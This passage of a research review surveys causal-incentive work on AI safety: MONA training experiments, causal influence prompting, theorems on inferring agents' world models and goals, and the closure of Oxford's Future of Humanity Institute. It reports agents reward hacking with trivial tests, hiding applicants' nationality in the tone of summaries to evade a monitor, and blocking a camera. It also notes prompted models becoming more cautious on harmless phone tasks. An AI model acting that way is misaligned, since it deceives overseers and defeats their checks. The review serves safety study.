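$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

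The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer at the time. The overseer must approve each step without seeing its outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to explain why this should work. In ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward. With MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes for the current action, so the paths stop at its immediate result. The instrumental control test rules out incentives over later states and rewards, but leaves an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action sound useful. The theorem also states that an ordinary agent has an incentive over all later states, which is stronger than the proof supports, because the graphical test shows only that the diagram admits one.

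### Three tests of MONA

In the first of three environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant.

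The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs, MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had instructed the model to program badly at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

In a loan test, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while one that used it could reach 1.

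The ordinary agents scored above 0.4, although a monitor that checked the summaries for nationality found almost nothing. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. When two applicants had identical finances, the summary was reassuring for the Welsh one, whom the data marked for acceptance, and doubtful for the English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agents' performance collapsed, while the MONA agents' scores stayed close to 0.4.

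The monitor may not have caused the agents to hide their reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The test does show that ordinary training can produce a hidden code without anyone suggesting one to the model.

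The last environment comes from a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box, so it does better by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. When the researchers started from an agent that always blocked the camera, it stopped doing so after MONA training, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

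Results were inconclusive in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents only experimented with it before returning to competitive bidding.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA agents will generally earn less reward than ordinary ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, the winning move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. With perfect approval, the method would find an optimal policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The loss of reward is therefore largest where people don't understand the best plans.

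The overseer can reduce this drawback by looking at outcomes, but doing so brings the problem back. In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model finished each case, and approval depended on the result. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality in its decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, so the overseer's judgement limits what the agent can safely learn.

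MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test case and prints the expected answer. Designers have to keep the steps small enough to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a much more capable system. The method doesn't guarantee against multi-step cheating either, since an agent can carry out the first half of a trick for unrelated reasons and then learn the second half. An agent may also have acquired goals that its training didn't directly reward, which was Turner's objection to predicting behaviour from objectives.

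For these reasons, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could usually detect and correct. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

### Giving the diagram to the agent

In all the work described above, people draw the diagram and the agent never sees it. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues at KAIST, a university in South Korea, had language models draw their own diagrams. They built their method on PyCID, the library that Fox, Everitt, Carey and others had released.

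Before starting a task, the model builds a diagram by adding nodes and arrows one at a time, and a program checks the result for loops and disconnected parts. For an agent that runs code, the diagram might link both the code and the decision to run or reject it to two utility nodes, helpfulness and safety. The system then puts the diagram in the prompt as a list of nodes and arrows. At each step of the task, the model identifies where it is in the diagram, considers the consequences of its action, and updates the diagram if it has learned something new.

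Hahm and colleagues compared this with a basic prompt and an existing prompt that told the model to put safety first, using 4,050 cases of harmful code. The percentages below show how often each model refused and how often the harmful code ran and achieved its purpose.

| Model | Refused: basic | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm done: basic | Harm done: safety prompt | Harm done: diagram |
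|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 | 69.9 | 54.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 | 73.1 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 52.1 |

The diagram helped every model, but the harmful code still succeeded in about a third to just over half of cases, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a diagram refused 86% of 35 risky tasks that involved operating a phone. On a benchmark of more openly harmful requests, the diagram improved less on the existing safety prompt.

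Hahm and colleagues report no noticeable excess of refusals on harmless phone tasks. This understates the drawback, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer of these tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages. Some users would welcome being asked.

The method uses the form of a causal influence diagram more than the theory. The agent reasons about consequences in words and doesn't apply the graphical tests for incentives. The model also supplies the utility nodes, so they represent the goals it identifies as appropriate, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

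## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its world model and goals, 2024 to 2026

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram and an objective, but nobody can write down either with much confidence for a large language model. From 2024 onwards, Everitt and others at Google DeepMind worked in the opposite direction, asking what an observer can infer about an agent's world model and goals from its choices. In three papers, they proved two theorems about what a capable agent must have learned and a set of limits on what an observer can infer from its behaviour. Everyone who wrote those papers was at Google DeepMind, while a wider group worked on measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal.

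### Recovering a causal model from an agent's guesses

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment. In their setting, the agent makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the environment. The setting also includes an observer who knows the agent's utility function and which variables matter, but not how those variables influence one another.

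Somebody then changes the environment. A change, or shift, resets a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for instance by fixing its value. It can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened and has to decide without any retraining. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, and the theorem requires this loss to be at most δ under every shift σ:

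$$\mathbb E^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\mathbb E^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\le\;\delta$$

The sprinkler example shows how the observer recovers the model. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing, without looking, whether the grass is green. The observer can force the sprinkler on or off, and can announce the probability that somebody will paint the grass. An agent with no regret guesses "green" whenever green is more likely than not. The observer varies this probability and notes where the guess changes.

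| Sprinkler | Paint | Guess changes when the chance of painting reaches | Implied chance of green grass without paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced on | Brown | 50% | 1 |
| Forced off | Green | 28.6% | 0.3 |
| Left alone | Brown | 2.0% | 0.51 |

In the second row, for example, the grass is green with probability 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.3 = 0.5 at the point where the guess changes. The figure of 0.51 is a weighted average of 1 and 0.3, so the sprinkler must be on 30% of the time. The observer now has the whole model without looking at the lawn. Forcing the sprinkler on or off changes what the agent expects of the grass, so the guesses also show the direction of the arrow, which a log of sprinklers and grass would not.

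The general proof works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time. If the agent has no regret, the observer can recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This fails only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The result also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about it.

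Regret makes the observer's estimates less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.1, it can give either answer whenever the chance of green grass is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the observer can only place the 0.3 in the second row between 0.22 and 0.36. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak influences may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated random environments with two hidden variables.

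They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A doctor who can assess those patients well from the first day must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

An old complaint about causal methods in AI safety is that nobody has the causal models they need. In principle, people could extract such a model from a sufficiently robust AI system. But the theorem requires good performance under every such change to every relevant variable, which is far more than anyone could test. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the model.

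The theorem assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so it also leaves out the cases incentive analysis was designed for, such as a recommender that shifts its users' opinions. Richens and Everitt think the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. They define a world model as a table of transition probabilities, each the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

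A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

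To extract the table, an observer offers the agent pairs of goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose the mouse on the ice, which slips 10% of the time, has to try stepping right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It can aim to land on the right either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 8, "more than eight" is the better choice, with a 74% chance of success, but when *r* is 9, "at most nine" is better, with a 65% chance. If the mouse always chooses correctly, an observer who sees it switch between these two values of *r* can infer that a step to the right works between 84% and 93% of the time. With 100 attempts, the corresponding switch narrows the range to between 89.4% and 90.4%.

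The theorem covers agents that sometimes choose badly. Writing P for the true transition probability and P̂ for the estimate,

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.9, the largest possible errors are:

| Agent's success, relative to the best possible | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
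| At least 10% | 0.134 | 0.042 |

An agent with a modest success rate on very long goals must therefore know its environment well, even if it usually fails. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent in the top left cell could be wrong by 0.005, five times the true figure, so it might know nothing about an unlikely accident.

An agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if its goals must all be achieved with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities are. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore doesn't need a world model, though it may have one.

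The researchers tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as the inverse square root of the goal depth. Average competence may be enough to recover a world model in practice, though this was one small artificial environment.

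The result shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it when planning. The result also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

Pursuing new goals takes less knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a fan. A transition table can predict that both will come on without recording whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan. That prediction is enough for any goal involving the two. But if somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know whether the fan depends on the lamp's circuit, and only the 2024 theorem guarantees that the agent knows this.

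### What observation in one environment leaves open

Developers usually observe a system in one setting and then have to decide whether to use it in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much a system's behaviour in the first setting can tell us about its behaviour in the second. They assume that the AI system acts on its own causal model and picks whatever that model rates highest. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of each decision in the first setting.

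In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure. Doctors are considering using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Their recovery rate was 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0.

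Nobody has seen what would happen to the other 60% at that blood pressure, so the system could believe anything about them. It could believe that treatment 1 would work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage it attributes to treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

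The system's choice would be predictable if the new conditions were more familiar. If 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally, and the recovery rates among them stayed the same, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so any grounded system would choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. The table gives the lower bound their methods establish on each treatment's advantage over the other, as judged by the system. Observers can rule out a treatment only if the other's figure is above zero.

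| Situation | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Same, but the system's beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same drug and correct beliefs, but the system pursues its own measure of health, which matches at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but an older population in which 90% of patients have that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
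| Blood pressure now works in some unknown new way | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any data. The system's past behaviour rules out nothing if its only information is that something has changed, or if its own measure of health has no known relation to recorded recoveries. The second case worries people who think training may instil unintended goals.

Even when the setting stays the same, behaviour can never show whether a system believes its decisions are counterfactually fair, because any record of its behaviour is compatible with both no fairness gap and a large one. Observers can narrow its beliefs about harm to a range. In the example, 60% of all patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so the share who would recover only with treatment 0 is between zero and 40%.

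Data from further environments narrows the range of models a system might hold. So does knowledge of the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery within a certain group of patients. The diagrams that incentive analysis depends on are therefore also useful here.

### How the three results fit together

The results differ mainly in how much behaviour the observer gets to see.

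| What the observer sees | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|
| Good decisions under every shift, for one objective | Causal model of everything that affects the objective |
| Competent pursuit of many long goals in one environment | Transition probabilities of that environment |
| Decisions and outcomes in one environment, for one objective | A range of possible decisions elsewhere, which may exclude nothing |

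The optimistic theorems are therefore consistent with the pessimistic one, but they help less with prediction than their titles suggest. To know that an agent performs well under every shift, somebody would have to test it under every shift, which would leave little to predict. The theorems are more useful for understanding training, because they imply that developers can't build a broadly capable agent that has learned nothing about how its environment works.

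The results also concern different models. The two optimistic theorems recover the true workings of the environment, which a competent agent must have captured. Bellot and colleagues study the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong outside the setting where it was tested. Richens and colleagues partly connect the two. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, their procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. An observer could therefore learn more by asking an agent to choose between many goals than by watching it pursue one.

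Critics most often question the assumption of rationality. Representation theorems in economics show that anyone whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as if maximising expected utility, but Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems aren't that consistent. They avoid the problem by assuming only that the agent is competent. Bellot and colleagues first assume that the system maximises expected utility, then relax this so that it reliably prefers one decision to another only when it is better by some margin, which makes prediction even harder.

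### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Discovering Agents* offered a yes-or-no test for whether a system adapts its policy to its effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Matt MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli were at Imperial College London, James Fox was at Oxford and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Everitt was at Google DeepMind. They thanked Carey for feedback.

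The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues compare two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that it acts at random. The other assumes that it pursues a certain utility function with some degree of reliability, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, the second prediction is

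$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]\big)$$

where a larger β means a more reliable pursuit of the goal. The score is the improvement in average log probability over the random prediction, using whichever β predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\big]$$

Here *k* is the number of available actions, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

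Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

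Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for something it can't influence. If the goal is unknown, the analyst can search over many utility functions and take the highest score. This measures how goal-directed the system is towards certain variables, without assuming which values of them it favours. For example, the analyst could find that a recommender is strongly directed at its users' preferences even if nobody had guessed which way it was pushing them.

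The measure also gives a new result about instrumental goals. If a decision can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Evidence of a long-term goal should therefore appear early, provided the analyst measures everything through which the decision affects the later outcome.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid where wind blows an agent towards a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent remained optimal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

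That experiment shows that the score measures the evidence for a goal, which depends on the task and the chosen variables as well as on the agent. Any system that always acts the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. Computing the score also requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for anything large.

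### Language models that use less than their full ability

A system can also score badly on a task because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In symbols,

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

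Suppose a model's towers would average 15 cm if it built them at random and 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, and the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

The tasks took place in a text simulation with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm.

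| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities the researchers tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
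| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting to work out what a model would achieve with full effort. For the first task, they took the errors the model had made when asked only to estimate a height, added them to the true heights, and picked the two blocks that then looked tallest.

In March and April 2025, they tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Several models scored about 1 on cognitive effort.

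The most common failure was measuring too few times. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Conversation length didn't explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

Goal-directedness differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness on it because they did nearly as well as their separate abilities allowed. The ranking of models was roughly the same on all four tasks. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash,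 telling the model to "really go for it" helped but didn't bring it close to full effort, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt.

The score depends on the assumption that a model tries its hardest on the short tests. If it doesn't, the researchers underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score may also reflect a competing aim, such as keeping answers short, which developers often train models to do. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the simulation's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. All eight ranked models are now several generations old, so the ranking doesn't cover today's agents, although anyone can run the published tests on them.

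Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to behavioural measures in general, arguing that they fail when goals are vague or incompletely specified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. The block tasks avoid these difficulties by giving one model one goal with an exact score. This makes the results clear but a poor guide to open-ended work, where people most want to know what goal a system is pursuing.

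### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add the objection that a system with the wrong goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. They therefore tested the model's behaviour and also examined its internal activity. None of the nine authors was at Google DeepMind or Oxford.

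They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, as it moved through grids towards a target square. The model could see the whole grid. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). It made no mistakes on open grids of any size, and was right 67% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

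When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, a habit from training competed with the goal in the prompt.

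The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the target within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Accuracy in reconstructing the grid fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards, but a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

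The researchers then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. These two causes can't be told apart from behaviour alone. But some of the agreement may be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. In full mazes, where there is usually only one good move, the figure was 37%.

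A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The maps are therefore evidence of what the model represents, but not yet of why it makes its moves.

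## The hiring freeze, the closure and who carried the work on, 2020 to 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was winding down for most of the time that Oxford and DeepMind researchers wrote together about incentives. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, about when Oxford stopped FHI from hiring.

### The freeze and the closure

Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 for an initial three years. According to the institute's closing statement, it met "increasing administrative headwinds" over time in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

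Oxford has said much less. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also praised the institute's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue in the field. The student newspaper Cherwell received a slightly different statement, which called the decision "difficult" but, like the first, gave no reason for it.

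*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, gives a much fuller history, mostly from FHI's side. The head of the philosophy faculty declined an interview, and the university answered detailed questions with its standard statement. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996. That August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure.

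Former staff believed that the faculty was deliberately throttling FHI. They joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant paid into FHI's account. But some of them also blamed the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for junior researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter in which he criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI had also grown larger than its host, the philosophy faculty, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, so it was possible for a centre to operate under the faculty's rules.

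None of these complaints concerned research on incentives. Under the freeze, FHI could take on no new staff or research scholars, apart from occasional exceptions that it had to negotiate, and by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. This mattered less for the causal work, because a few people who were already there could prove theorems about diagrams. Projects that needed to grow suffered most. Jan Kulveit, for example, had led a team that forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

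Senior staff considered saving the institute by joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these happened. Lewis Hammond, who worked on causal games and had joined FHI in 2019, told Ough that the institute had felt for some time as if it "was dying a slow death". He was at a desk in its office in March 2024 when a university IT worker asked for the computer back because FHI was closing.

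### Whose names are on the papers

The table lists the main papers in this line of work and their authors' affiliations. Authors with two affiliations appear in both columns. The table includes one paper not yet mentioned, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), in which Hammond, James Fox, Everitt, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge first defined subgames on influence diagrams.

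| Year | Paper | FHI | Oxford, without naming FHI | DeepMind | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Armstrong | – | Orseau | – |
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives* | – | – | Everitt, Ortega, Barnes, Legg | – |
| 2019 | *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* | – | – | Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna | Hutter (Australian National University) |
| 2020 | *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | – | Carey | Langlois, Everitt, Legg | Langlois (Toronto) |
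| 2020 | *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* | Armstrong | – | Leike, Orseau, Legg | – |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | – | Carey | Everitt, Langlois, Ortega, Legg | Langlois (Toronto) |
| 2021 | *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* | – | – | Langlois, Everitt | Langlois (Toronto) |
| 2021 | *Equilibrium Refinements* | – | Hammond, Fox, Abate, Wooldridge | Everitt | – |
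| 2022 | *Path-Specific Objectives* | – | Farquhar, Carey | Farquhar, Everitt | – |
| 2022 | *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information* | – | Van Merwijk, Carey | Everitt | – |
| 2022 | *Discovering Agents* | – | – | Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar, Richens, Everitt | MacDermott (Imperial) |
| 2023 | *Human Control* | – | Carey | Everitt | – |
| 2023 | *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | – | Hammond, Fox, Carey, Abate, Wooldridge | Everitt | – |
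| 2023 | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | – | – | Everitt | Ward, Belardinelli, Toni (Imperial) |
| 2024 | *Robust agents learn causal world models* | – | – | Richens, Everitt | – |
| 2024 | *The Reasons that Agents Act* | – | – | Everitt | Ward, MacDermott, Belardinelli, Toni (Imperial) |
| 2024 | *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | – | Fox | Everitt | MacDermott, Belardinelli (Imperial), Fox (London Initiative for Safe AI) |
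| 2025 | *General agents contain world models* | – | – | Richens, Abel, Bellot, Everitt | – |
| 2025 | *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* | – | – | Bellot, Richens, Everitt | – |
| 2025 | The paper on MONA | – | – | Farquhar, Varma and others | – |
| 2026 | *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* | – | – | – | Jørgensen, Weichwald (Copenhagen), Hammond (Cooperative AI Foundation) |

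FHI appears as an affiliation on two of the 21 papers, both times for Stuart Armstrong. Carey listed only "University of Oxford" on five papers and the Department of Statistics on the sixth, *Human Control*. A reader judging by affiliations alone would conclude that FHI had little to do with incentive diagrams.

The affiliations given on the papers are poor evidence of where people worked and whom they talked to, so nobody can calculate the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) share of the research from them. They probably record which department administered a person's degree or contract. FHI listed Carey as its own researcher when it announced the working group. Hammond had been at FHI for four years when the main paper on causal games came out, but the contact address on it belongs to the computer science department. Chris van Merwijk gave an address in the philosophy faculty, which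 housed FHI but also many people with no connection to it.

The main papers are better evidence of when Oxford and DeepMind researchers wrote together. From 2020 to 2023, eight of the eleven had authors at both. From 2024 to 2026, one of the seven did. Which papers count as "main" is a judgement, and a few different choices would change these fractions, but not enough to remove the fall. The fall also came late, since six of the joint papers date from 2021 to 2023, when the hiring freeze was already in force.

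### Who paid for the research

The acknowledgements suggest that the freeze on fundraising did so little harm partly because the researchers had other funding. Hammond and Fox had doctoral studentships from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder. Hammond's came through a general training partnership, and Fox's through a doctoral centre for autonomous intelligent machines. For *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues thank the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Canada's research council for science and engineering. Farquhar and colleagues had support from DeepMind, EPSRC, the Leverhulme Trust and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university research groups. Carey and Everitt name no funder in *Human Control*.

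These lists don't include FHI's best-known backers, such as Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, all listed as funders in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. If the acknowledgements are complete, the causal papers depended on studentships and grants that the philosophy faculty's freeze mostly didn't affect.

The funding acknowledgements may be incomplete, because authors usually thank the funder of a project or studentship but seldom mention who pays an ordinary salary. Carey was a research fellow at FHI around the time of *Agent Incentives*, and FHI may have paid for that post from its own funds.

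DeepMind helped to pay for the path-specific objectives paper and for Armstrong's 2020 paper on learning a reward function, both of which had Oxford authors. Some of the Oxford work therefore depended on the company's money years before FHI closed.

### Where the members went

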